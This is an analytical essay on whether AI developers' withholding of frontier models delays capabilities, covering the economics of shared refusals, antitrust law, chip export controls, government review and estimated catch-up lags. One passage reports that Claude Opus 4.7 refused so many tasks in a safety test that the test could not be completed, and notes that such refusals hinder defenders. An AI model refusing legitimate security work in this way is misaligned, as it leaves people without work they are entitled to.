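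The five per cent figure understates Anthropic's loss because the whole market was growing. If Anthropic had kept its 20.7 per cent share, it would have handled about 6.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, which is about one trillion, or 18 per cent, more than it did. Z.ai gained 1.9 trillion over the same period, so by this measure at most about half of its gain could have come from Anthropic. Anthropic's loss may have been larger, since Fable 5 was available for less than four days of the first week and might have gone on gaining users.

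### Separating the shutdown from GLM-5.2's launch

Z.ai did not announce GLM-5.2 until Tuesday 16 June, four days after the shutdown. If people who lost Fable 5 had sought a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.1 should have gained traffic in between. Instead it handled 42 billion tokens on Saturday, 36 billion on Sunday and 50 billion on Monday, all below its earlier average of 63 billion. Z.ai's traffic then jumped to 262 billion on the day of the announcement and 600 billion the day after. The launch seems to have caused most of the rise.

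The shutdown may still have helped. Developers who had just lost their best model had more reason to try a new one, particularly one that sold for a tenth of the price and ranked second only to Opus 4.8 on three long coding tests, according to *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*. The effects of the shutdown and of the new model's own appeal overlap after 16 June, and these figures cannot separate them.

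Open-weight models had also been gaining on OpenRouter long before June. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found in April that Chinese open-weight developers' share of the traffic it tracked had grown from almost nothing to more than half in twelve months. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026), first published ten days before the shutdown, puts the share for all open-weight models at 69 per cent. A popular new release from Z.ai would probably have gained users in any month of 2026.

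OpenAI's gain was smaller than Z.ai's but may have more to do with the shutdown. Its traffic rose by about 70 per cent, nearly all of it in the first full week without Fable 5. Token counts may also understate how much work moved. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, GPT-5.5 uses about 16,000 tokens on a task for which Opus 4.8 uses 41,000 and GLM-5.2 uses 42,000. If prompts follow the same ratio, OpenAI's extra 0.6 trillion tokens represent about as much work as 1.5 trillion on Claude, which is not far short of Z.ai's whole gain.

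GLM's gain was small in dollar terms. At list prices, its extra 1.9 trillion prompt tokens a week cost users about $1.9 million. The same sum would have bought 190 billion tokens of Fable 5, or about three per cent of Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter in the week of the release. Codesota makes the same point about OpenRouter as a whole, where tokens from the expensive suppliers cost 10 to 30 times as much as the others. Spending by company in these weeks would be better evidence than token counts, but *Quantitative Analysis* measures only traffic.

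OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. OpenAI serves around a billion people, yet had less than five per cent of the traffic there. Tunguz (2026) found in August that 84 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens went to models below the state of the art, which suggests that its users care a lot about price. They can also change models by editing a line of code. A bank that buys Claude through a cloud contract would have found it much harder to switch to GLM, so the shift to open-weight models was probably smaller across the whole market than on OpenRouter.

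Even the basic counts are uncertain. The June update of Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* puts DeepSeek at three trillion tokens a day, about three times what the shares in *Quantitative Analysis* imply. The two figures may cover different kinds of tokens or different days. Within a single set of figures, the direction of changes is more reliable than their size.

Total traffic did not fall when Fable 5 became unavailable. Buyers replaced essentially all of the lost tokens, mostly from the same company, but not all of the lost capability. During those three weeks, no buyer could be sure of getting a model as capable as Fable 5, and OpenAI had agreed to a government request to restrict the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. People doing ordinary programming would hardly have noticed the difference. Those who needed the extra capability had to wait, and they are the group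 safety refusals are usually aimed at.

### How these buyers compare with prisons

States looking for execution drugs were more determined than most of Fable 5's users, and they showed it by paying about thirty times the normal price. The Pentagon was also determined, but it didn't need to overpay because large companies were competing for its business. It mainly needed time, and it could wait because it still had Claude.

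States also had more substitutes than the Pentagon did. They could switch to another drug, buy from a pharmacy or use an execution method that didn't require drugs. The Pentagon wanted a near-frontier model from a company it trusted with secrets, which presumably ruled out Chinese open-weight models and left OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI as the main candidates. If those three had also insisted on Anthropic's two restrictions, the Pentagon would have had to accept the restrictions, use weaker models or try to compel a supplier.

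The two cases differ most in the buyer's power to punish a seller that refused. Drug makers earned their money from hospitals, so a state prison department had little to threaten them with, and campaigners could put more pressure on them than the buyers could. An American AI company depends on the federal government for contracts and for permission to export, and its other customers may depend on the government too. Several commentators saw the June export order as further punishment for the Pentagon dispute, although the government gave a security reason and its motive is unclear from the evidence.

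## Turning one firm's refusal into a shared one

Two days before the Pentagon's deadline in February 2026, Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* urged OpenAI, Google and xAI to stand by Anthropic's two restrictions. It argued that the makers of frontier models had leverage over the Pentagon because so few such models exist, but only if they used it together. xAI had already agreed to supply its Grok model for classified work without restrictions, and OpenAI soon made its own deal. Among drug makers, by contrast, all the other approved sellers had joined Lundbeck's refusal within about five years.

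### Why drug makers followed one another

No approved manufacturer depended on sales for a few dozen executions a year, and being known for those sales could cost a company far more than they earned. Reprieve's *Helping pharmaceutical companies stop their medicines being used to kill* warns companies about news coverage of botched executions, lawsuits (the family of a prisoner executed in Ohio sued Hospira) and nervous investors. It cites a report that the drug maker Mylan took a $70 million hit. Reprieve was campaigning against these sales and had reason to stress the risks, but the companies' behaviour suggests they believed the warning.

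Each refusal also put more pressure on the firms still selling. Reprieve told them that as their group shrank, they risked becoming the states' "go-to" suppliers. It also offered confidential help with distribution controls, which made refusing easier.

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose two drug makers could each supply prisons, and execution sales earn $0.2 million a year in total. Bad publicity, lawsuits and lost investors cost $4 million a year, shared among the firms that still sell. A firm that refuses spends $1 million a year to control its distributors. In each cell, firm A's result comes first.

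| $ million a year | B sells | B refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sells | −1.9, −1.9 | −3.8, −1.0 |
| A refuses | −1.0, −3.8 | −1.0, −1.0 |

Firm A does better by refusing whether or not B does, and its advantage grows from $0.9 million to $2.8 million once B has refused. If the pressure were weaker, say $1.5 million, A would keep selling as long as B did, because selling would lose it $0.65 million and refusing $1.0 million. Once B had refused, selling would lose A $1.3 million and refusing still $1.0 million, so A would refuse too. One firm's refusal can therefore lead another to refuse. A sole maker such as Lundbeck bears all the pressure from the start, which may be why it acted early.

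### Why a rival's refusal tempts AI developers

An AI developer's most capable model is its main product. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion, notes Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

Suppose two developers have each finished a dangerous new model. If both release their models, each earns $10 billion a year. If only one does, it earns $18 billion and the other earns $2 billion from its older models. If neither does, each earns $8 billion from older models. Releases also lead to accidents, lawsuits and stricter regulation, which cost each firm $5 billion if both release and $4 billion if only one does.

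| $ billion a year | B releases | B withholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A releases | 5, 5 | 14, −2 |
| A withholds | −2, 14 | 8, 8 |

Each AI developer does better by releasing, regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if both withheld. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to these companies. When a rival refuses, the remaining seller's result rises from 5 to 14 for AI developers but falls from −1.9 to −3.8 for drug makers.

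Each firm would do better to withhold the model if releasing it carried a penalty of more than $7 billion a year. A binding deal would also make withholding the better choice, since the firms would then be choosing between $8 billion a year each if they withhold together and $5 billion each if they release together. But if an outside developer would take more than $3 billion a year from each firm while they withheld, they would do better to release together. A shared refusal therefore has to include anyone who could soon match the model.

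These incentives apply to whole models more than to single uses. Helping someone build a biological weapon would earn a developer almost nothing and could ruin its reputation, so its incentives in this case resemble the drug makers'. Several developers added safeguards against this use in 2025 without a pact. The Pentagon contract was also a tiny part of Anthropic's revenue, but the Pentagon could punish Anthropic for refusing and reward a rival for accepting.

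### Pledges that depend on rivals

A developer can promise to hold back if its rivals do. Anthropic made three promises of this kind when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
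- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI's own work has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Mythos Preview's hacking skill alone would not have met that test. But *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said in September that progress had been drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The promises may therefore start to matter soon.

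Anthropic's commitments do not cover the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic then has no significant lead, and because one rival is careless, it does not have to match the others. The policy says Anthropic would still strongly consider a pause. About fourteen developers are at or within reach of the frontier, so it may be hard to find a time when every relevant one is careful.

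Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Amodei's remedy is to give outside evaluators lasting access to each company, much like an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this on its own and that OpenAI said it would do the same. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that by November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. If the evaluators can see enough, each firm could check that the others are keeping their promises, except for any developer that refuses to let evaluators in.

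Developers have sometimes held back without waiting for rivals. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its model training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei disclosed a training delay in November. A firm may hold back when it expects to suffer most of the harm from an accident. That is more likely with an accident during training than with misuse by customers.

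### Agreements and competition law

Developers could agree directly to slow down. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Within nine hours of Amodei publishing his essay on 12 September, the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

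Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce what subscribers get for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption. By that standard, the drug makers would have been safe as long as each made its own decision, and most had their own reasons to refuse. AI developers have a greater need for an agreement, which is legally riskier.

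American courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal "per se", which means the courts will not hear a justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a coordinated pause looks like one, according to an analysis in Lawfare. Under the other main approach, the "rule of reason", a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, but safety might not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court rejected the claim that a ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

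Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one before starting work. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration had dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. An American waiver would not change European law, and Constantin writes that companies have nobody in Europe to ask for one.

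Companies are more likely to get guidance from the competition authorities than an antitrust exemption. In November, most of the competition experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan they describe. Evan Miller, a lawyer, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate implies (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). A business review letter could probably cover shared tests or safeguards, but an agreement to stop training would be much harder to clear.

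American developers are not working together to stop Chinese firms from distilling their models, partly because they fear that doing so would break competition law, according to Just Security. Such cooperation would not reduce any American firm's output and might make Chinese firms take longer to catch up. Congress could protect it with a law like the existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks, an option that Lawfare also describes. Even a legal agreement among the four biggest developers would leave out Meta and every Chinese developer.

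### Chips and cloud contracts

Cloud companies that rent out AI chips could set conditions for using them, such as outside tests before any training run above a certain size. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to comply because they rent nearly all their computing capacity. But Google and SpaceXAI own chips and train their own models, so they would be setting conditions for their competitors. A cloud company that acted alone could lose a customer to another, though this is less likely while chips are scarce. If cloud companies acted together, they would face the same competition law as the developers.

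Chip makers can reach more developers, but they need a government's help to refuse a whole country. US export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese firms can buy, and these controls work better against leaders than against followers. A 90-day frontier run would need 217,000 H100-equivalents, while the same arithmetic gives about 1,300 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Smugglers may have brought roughly 100,000 chips into China in 2024, which is less than half of what the frontier run needs but enough for nearly 80 runs like Kimi K2.5's at once. Experiments might multiply a follower's needs by four to eight, and newer models are larger, but smuggling on this scale would still matter.

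A Chinese developer can also rent chips abroad, at a site such as Nusajaya in Malaysia. A limit on shipping chips to China does not by itself prevent this.

According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei wants Congress to pass three bills on chips: the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts. Mowshowitz supports them too, though he says he has not read them in full. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are. That would help against smuggling but much less against renting, because a rented chip stays where its owner declared it.

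None of these controls makes an American developer refuse anything. By slowing the followers, they could make a refusal by the leaders last longer.

### Checks on customers

AI developers' terms of use resemble the written promises that Lundbeck required from buyers of pentobarbital, and the identity checks that OpenAI and Anthropic run on security professionals resemble Lundbeck's review of each order. How much control these measures give a developer depends on where the model runs.

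| Product | What the seller can see | What the seller can cut off | What the buyer keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug sold through one distributor | Each order | The next delivery | Stock that lasts about 18 months |
| Closed model on the developer's service | Each request | All further use, at once | Answers already received |
| Closed model on the customer's own system | Possibly nothing | The next version | A working copy |
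| Open-weight model | Nothing, once someone runs a copy | Future releases | A copy to modify and pass on |

A developer running its own service has more control than Lundbeck had, because a customer it cuts off has no stock to fall back on. But the developer has far more customers than a maker of hospital drugs, and a refused user can open another account under a false name. Identity checks are practical for a few thousand security researchers but would be expensive and intrusive for OpenAI's billion or so users.

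These checks would become a shared refusal only if every developer with a comparable closed model applied them, along with the cloud companies that sell those models. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark points out that most AI policy relies on a few companies being able to screen requests and identify customers, and that a strong open-weight model removes that control (*Import AI 465*).

The nonprofit SaferAI tested how GLM-5.2 responds to dangerous requests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. It refused none of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that could have harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Another group, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers can fix these flaws for all users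 at once, which Z.ai cannot do for downloaded copies of GLM-5.2.

Companies have begun to sell safeguards that run separately from the model. Mistral, for example, has released a small program that screens text and images against written rules. A cloud company could run it alongside GLM-5.2, but an attacker with a private copy of the model would leave it out. A shared refusal to supply open weights would therefore have to begin before the weights are published, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by only two weeks.

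### Government review before release

A government can require all developers to meet the same conditions, so they do not need to reach an agreement among themselves. The US government's review system is voluntary and much narrower. It follows an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, and officials discussed the details with leading companies in August.

*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking capabilities are supposed to submit them for testing before release. This probably covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026)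 also report that open-weight models from American companies are exempt. The system does not cover Chinese models.

Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns arose later. They had reason to think so, because the June export order had just shown that officials could force a model offline. A voluntary review may therefore work almost like a compulsory one for the three companies most likely to have an equal model in the first few months. After that, open-weight followers, which the review does not cover, matter more.

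Outsiders cannot tell exactly what the review tests. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The big companies had seen it but most open-source developers had not, and a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it made public (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

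Proposals from the companies go further. Clark writes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggests a standards body that would receive models up to 30 days before release. The scheme would start as voluntary and become law if it worked. Amodei's November essay outlines legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and rules on the overall pace of development. He wants to let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep developers liable for harm caused by carelessness. A month's review is short compared with a catch-up lag of several months. A speed limit could delay a capability much longer, but only where the law applies.

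### Objections to joint restraint

**Cartels.** Competitors who agree to sell less usually do it to raise prices. Several critics suspect the AI companies of this, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a "ruse". A Chamber of Commerce expert warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competition. Amodei can reply that he asked the government to mediate the talks or at least permit them, and that outside evaluators would watch the results.

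A competition authority could test this by asking whether the companies would still sign the deal if the model were harmless. In the table above they would not, since each earns $8 billion if both withhold and $10 billion, before the cost of harm, if both release. If withholding together let them save on training, raise prices and earn $12 billion each, they would profit from the deal even if the model were harmless. The companies' sales forecasts would help an authority tell the two cases apart.

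An agreement covering only releases could concentrate power by leaving a few companies with capabilities that nobody else has. Karpf argues that the industry should not police itself, least of all under the leadership of the company that is currently winning. This objection is strongest against private deals and weaker against rules that the government publishes and that also cover training and use inside the companies. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must prove their systems safe, and that they spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

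Open weights let researchers and defenders work without a large company's permission. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week, which a hospital cannot do. Both have a point. Opus 4.7's refusals would also have hindered a defender who needed to test an attack, so closed models can replace open ones for this work only if defenders can get exemptions. A narrower rule could withhold a model's weights only if it passes a set level of dangerous skill, leaving most open research alone. But since one base model supports many later improvements, a model below that level at release may later exceed it.

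**Handing over the lead.** The Trump administration wants American developers to stay ahead of China, and a slowdown that covers only American companies reduces their lead. Suppose they are *L* months ahead and slow to a fraction *v* of their normal speed while the followers continue as before. The lead shrinks by (1 − *v*) months every month, so it lasts *L*/(1 − *v*) months. During that time the leaders fall behind their original schedule by

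(1 − v) × L / (1 − v) = L

A six-month lead would allow a year at half speed before the followers caught up, or two years at three-quarters speed. Either way, the slowdown would delay new capabilities by six months in total. After that, the followers' speed would determine how soon new capabilities arrived.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels. Measured lags of roughly three to seven months are shorter than that, although the leaders' unreleased models would add some time. This calculation assumes that followers keep their speed as they approach. They might slow down if they have less to copy and face tighter limits on chips, which would lengthen the delay.

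The followers may also be less careful. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and Graham Webster of Stanford says China's AI rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. That seems right for a delay of a few months, but a delay of a year or more would probably need China's cooperation.

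Amodei ranks possible agreements with other governments by difficulty, ABC News reports. The easiest would ban narrow, plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it would not limit what either country trains or releases.

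## Estimating the net effect of restraint at the frontier

If one developer withholds a new capability, most buyers can probably get it from a rival within two weeks to four months. If every closed developer withholds it, buyers have to wait about four to seven months for an open-weight model if open-weight developers keep up their present pace, and perhaps twice as long if those developers depend on the leaders' work.

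### Assumptions

Let month 0 be when the first developer would have released a model with the capability. The next closed developer releases an equally capable model in month *a*, and an adequate open-weight model appears in month *b*. We assume that the next developer to release such a model sells it freely and has enough chips.

Restraint also has to last at least as long as the delay it is meant to cause. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 but released GPT-6 Astra in early September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That pause can't have delayed anything by more than about two months.

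The Mythos Preview case gives a range for *a*. A roughly comparable model came out after a little over two weeks, and going by the trend, an equal one would have taken three to four months. The range for *b*, four to seven months, comes from AISI's hacking tests in July, and AISI's later results broadly agree.

Part of the range for *b* comes from how the lag is defined. Epoch AI's average is four months if an open-weight model counts as level once the closed model is no longer significantly better, and six months if the open-weight model has to score higher outright. Some open-weight models are also further behind than the best ones. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American leaders, as Digital Watch reports in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

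These lags are all measured backwards, from a follower's model to the older closed model it matches. The delay from a refusal has to be measured forwards, from the withheld model to the first model that equals it, and it can be longer if the leader has just made a big jump. The blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind in July. But on their recent trends, Moonshot and Z.ai would need nearly nine months from April to match Mythos Preview, and Chinese models as a group would need 11 months.

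For hacking, that forecast already looks too slow. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, and Mythos 5 seems to be about as capable as Mythos Preview. That makes the forward lag six months, or seven if we go by when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were published. The lag may be longer for general capability.

### The estimate

| Months until buyers can get the capability | Easy to match, followers keep pace | Hard to match, followers keep pace | Easy to match, followers slow down | Hard to match, followers slow down |
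| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One closed developer withholds | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| All closed developers withhold | 4 | 7 | 8 | 14 |
| All withhold, and followers have half the compute | 6 | 10 | 9 | 17 |

The first row is the same under both assumptions because a closed rival at the frontier does not need the withheld model. That row applies only to buyers the rival will serve. If the rival's safeguards reliably stop a criminal group, that group has to wait for open weights even when only one developer withholds.

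The last two columns use a model from Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*. A follower that trails by a capability gap *G* advances through its own research, at speed *r*, and by learning from the leader, which closes a fraction *δ* of the gap each month. Its total speed is *r* + *δG*. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at that speed, and the follower draws level after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / r at the moment of the halt

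If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, it trailed by *L* = *G*/(*r* + *δG*) months. Dividing one by the other gives

T / L = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

If 80 per cent of the follower's progress came from the leader, *u* is about 3.9 and the ratio is 2. A lag of four to seven months then becomes a wait of eight to 14 months. Catching up takes longer than the lag because the follower has less left to learn from the leader as it gets closer.

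For the bottom row, Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so halving the followers' compute slows their own research by 29 per cent. They take 1.4 times as long if they rely entirely on their own research, but only 1.2 times as long if most of their progress comes from the leaders.

Halving is an illustration, and controls that missed rented chips would probably achieve less. Loosening the controls could do more harm than tightening them would help. In Gan's fuller model, where compute grows and better AI speeds up research, a follower six months behind normally needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader.

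Seven months may be too short for the hardest tasks. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into this network, which had stronger defences than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not complete it either, so the open-weight lag on this task has already passed three months and is still growing. AISI has not yet published results for other developers' newest models, so *a* is also unknown.

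### Whether followers slow down when leaders stop

The 80 per cent figure was inferred from forecasters' estimates rather than measured. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and that China would still need about a year to catch up if American developers halted, because China distils American models and uses American algorithms. Gan took a six-month lead and a one-year wait from that paper and calculated what share of Chinese progress must come from the leaders for both to hold. Gan and the paper are therefore not independent sources, and the result is sensitive to the estimates they share. With the same one-year wait, a four-month lead implies a share of 94 per cent, and an eight-month lead implies 58 per cent.

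If the followers depend on the leaders this heavily, American restraint might slow everyone without a treaty. mtslive makes this argument in *America First* but admits it is speculative, since nobody has measured how much of a Chinese model's capability comes from public American ones.

People who train models tend to doubt that followers depend so much on distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a writer at the AI developer Zyphra, argues that distilled answers mainly give a model a useful start, and that the large gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at tasks whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek trained one early reasoning model this way without any starting examples, though less efficiently. Chinese firms could also pay human experts to write examples, as American firms do. Zyphra distils other companies'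 models itself, so the writer knows the method but also has an interest in defending it.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reaches a similar view based on Anthropic's accusations. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek were too few to matter much. Moonshot and MiniMax may have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, enough to improve their post-training meaningfully. It still argues that distillation probably wasn't crucial and that restricting chips would hurt these companies far more.

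But followers also copy a leader's ideas and hire its staff. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold, and doubts that copied ideas make up the rest. If the leaders kept their models and methods secret, followers would have to pay for more failed experiments.

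Even complete secrecy by the leader would not stop followers. Setting the leader's contribution to zero in Gan's fuller model raises the wait from 12 months to about 20. In practice the wait would be shorter, because followers already have years of published methods and one another's open weights.

A partial slowdown best fits this evidence and GLM-5.3's rapid gains from post-training. If all closed developers withheld a moderately difficult capability, a reasonable guess for the delay would be eight months, halfway between the two assumptions. Anything from four to 14 months would be unsurprising.

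The assumptions matter more if the leaders stop training for a long time. Followers that keep their pace would pass them within four to seven months, after which the leaders' restraint would cause no further delay. But if followers depend on the leaders, they would slow sharply as they caught up. In Gan's fuller model, such a follower's own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's full speed. The leader could then stay ahead by devoting less than one per cent of its compute to capability research, compared with the 50 per cent it uses at full speed.

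That protection weakens as the follower's computing power grows. Gan estimates that if both sides paused for a year and the follower then broke the agreement, the follower would catch up in 8.6 months, not 12.

### What the restrained firm can still do

A firm that withholds a finished model can use it to help develop the next one. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. Interconnects notes that leading developers also use internal models to produce training data.

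Suppose a firm withholds a model from the public but uses it to make its own research 25 per cent faster. In four months the firm does five months' work, gaining a month on any rival without such a model. Its lead grows further if withholding the model also deprives followers of material they would have learned from. Withholding can therefore keep a capability from the public while leaving the firm further ahead than if it had sold the model. The 25 per cent is invented, and the real figure is uncertain. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, finds good evidence that AI research is rapidly becoming automated, but says it is less clear how much this will speed up progress.

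A wider lead helps if the purpose of the restraint is to keep a rival country behind. If the purpose is to stop a few companies from becoming too powerful, or to prevent AI from going wrong inside a laboratory, withholding leaves the danger in place and may increase it.

Not training the model avoids these dangers and the risk of theft. The AI Futures Project judges that American companies cannot yet reliably keep out another government's hackers. A government that steals a withheld model could therefore face almost no delay.

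But a modest cut in research adds little time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models the period between AI that automates the engineering of AI models and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. If developers halve the share of compute they give to capability research, it lasts only 22 months, because their total compute keeps growing. A common rule chosen for the developers' joint benefit would extend it to 69 months.

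A developer that follows the same rule alone achieves much less, since its rivals slow only partway. These numbers come from an assumed scenario with a very high risk of catastrophe, so comparing them is more useful than relying on any single date. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026 provides for safety audits but has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so it is not a rule of this kind.

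Some of the time gained by a pause may also be lost after it ends. A developer that resumes has more chips than when it stopped, and *How to think about slowing AI* warns that progress may then partly return to its old trend. Powerful AI would still arrive later, but society would have less time between the last warning signs and its arrival.

The AI Futures Project suggests a rule that companies wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. The public would then probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it to build the next one, which would reverse the usual effect of withholding.

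Releasing a model with safeguards does the least to slow followers, who can distil whatever the screens let through.

### When a delay of months is worth having

A delay is worth having if it lets someone finish a defence they would not otherwise have finished. After the Hugging Face break-in, Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time "to harden", Axios reported. How much society can harden in a few months depends on the defence.

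A delay of even a few weeks can help a large software company's customers, but the volunteers who maintain open-source software need much longer. At the rate that followed Project Glasswing, about 23 patches a week, a four-month delay would allow time to patch about 400 of the 4,458 reported flaws not known to be patched in November, or nine per cent. Even if nobody reported any more flaws, a 14-month delay would allow time to patch only 31 per cent.

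In October 2026, about six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a wave of critical vulnerabilities, including one in the programming platform GitLab, strained the specialists who respond to attacks. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees the strain as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now trying to patch the internet. He may be right, but six months' warning had not been enough to finish the patching.

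A delay of this length is poorly suited to developing vaccines. The fastest ever developed, for Covid-19, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first emergency approval, and researchers knew which virus they were fighting. When a developer withholds a model with dangerous biological skills, researchers don't know which pathogen to prepare for. The time would be better spent on defences that work against many pathogens, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

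New laws usually take too long unless somebody has already drafted them. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened company accounting rules, about eight months after Enron collapsed. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog estimates that an enforceable AI rule would take four to six years, because an agency also needs money, staff and public consultation. That seems too pessimistic for a simple order. The project itself thinks the US government could require a temporary pause with little preparation, though detailed risk limits would take longer.

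A delay achieves little if defenders don't know about the danger, have no money to act on it or are waiting for the withheld model themselves. It can do harm if buyers move to a more dangerous substitute.

When the aim is to keep a rival behind, the size of the capability gap matters as well as how many months the rival is behind. Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* says "the months are denser now". When progress is faster, a rival six months behind can have a much weaker model. Faster progress doesn't help software maintainers in this way, because a patch still takes as long to write as before.

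### Checklist for an announcement of restraint

1. Find out whether the firm has stopped training, withheld a finished model or only blocked some uses. If the model exists, ask whether the firm's own researchers are using it.
2. Check that the firm could otherwise have released the model now, with enough chips to serve it.
3. Look for an end date, or a condition for ending the restraint that outsiders can verify. The restraint cannot delay buyers for longer than it lasts.
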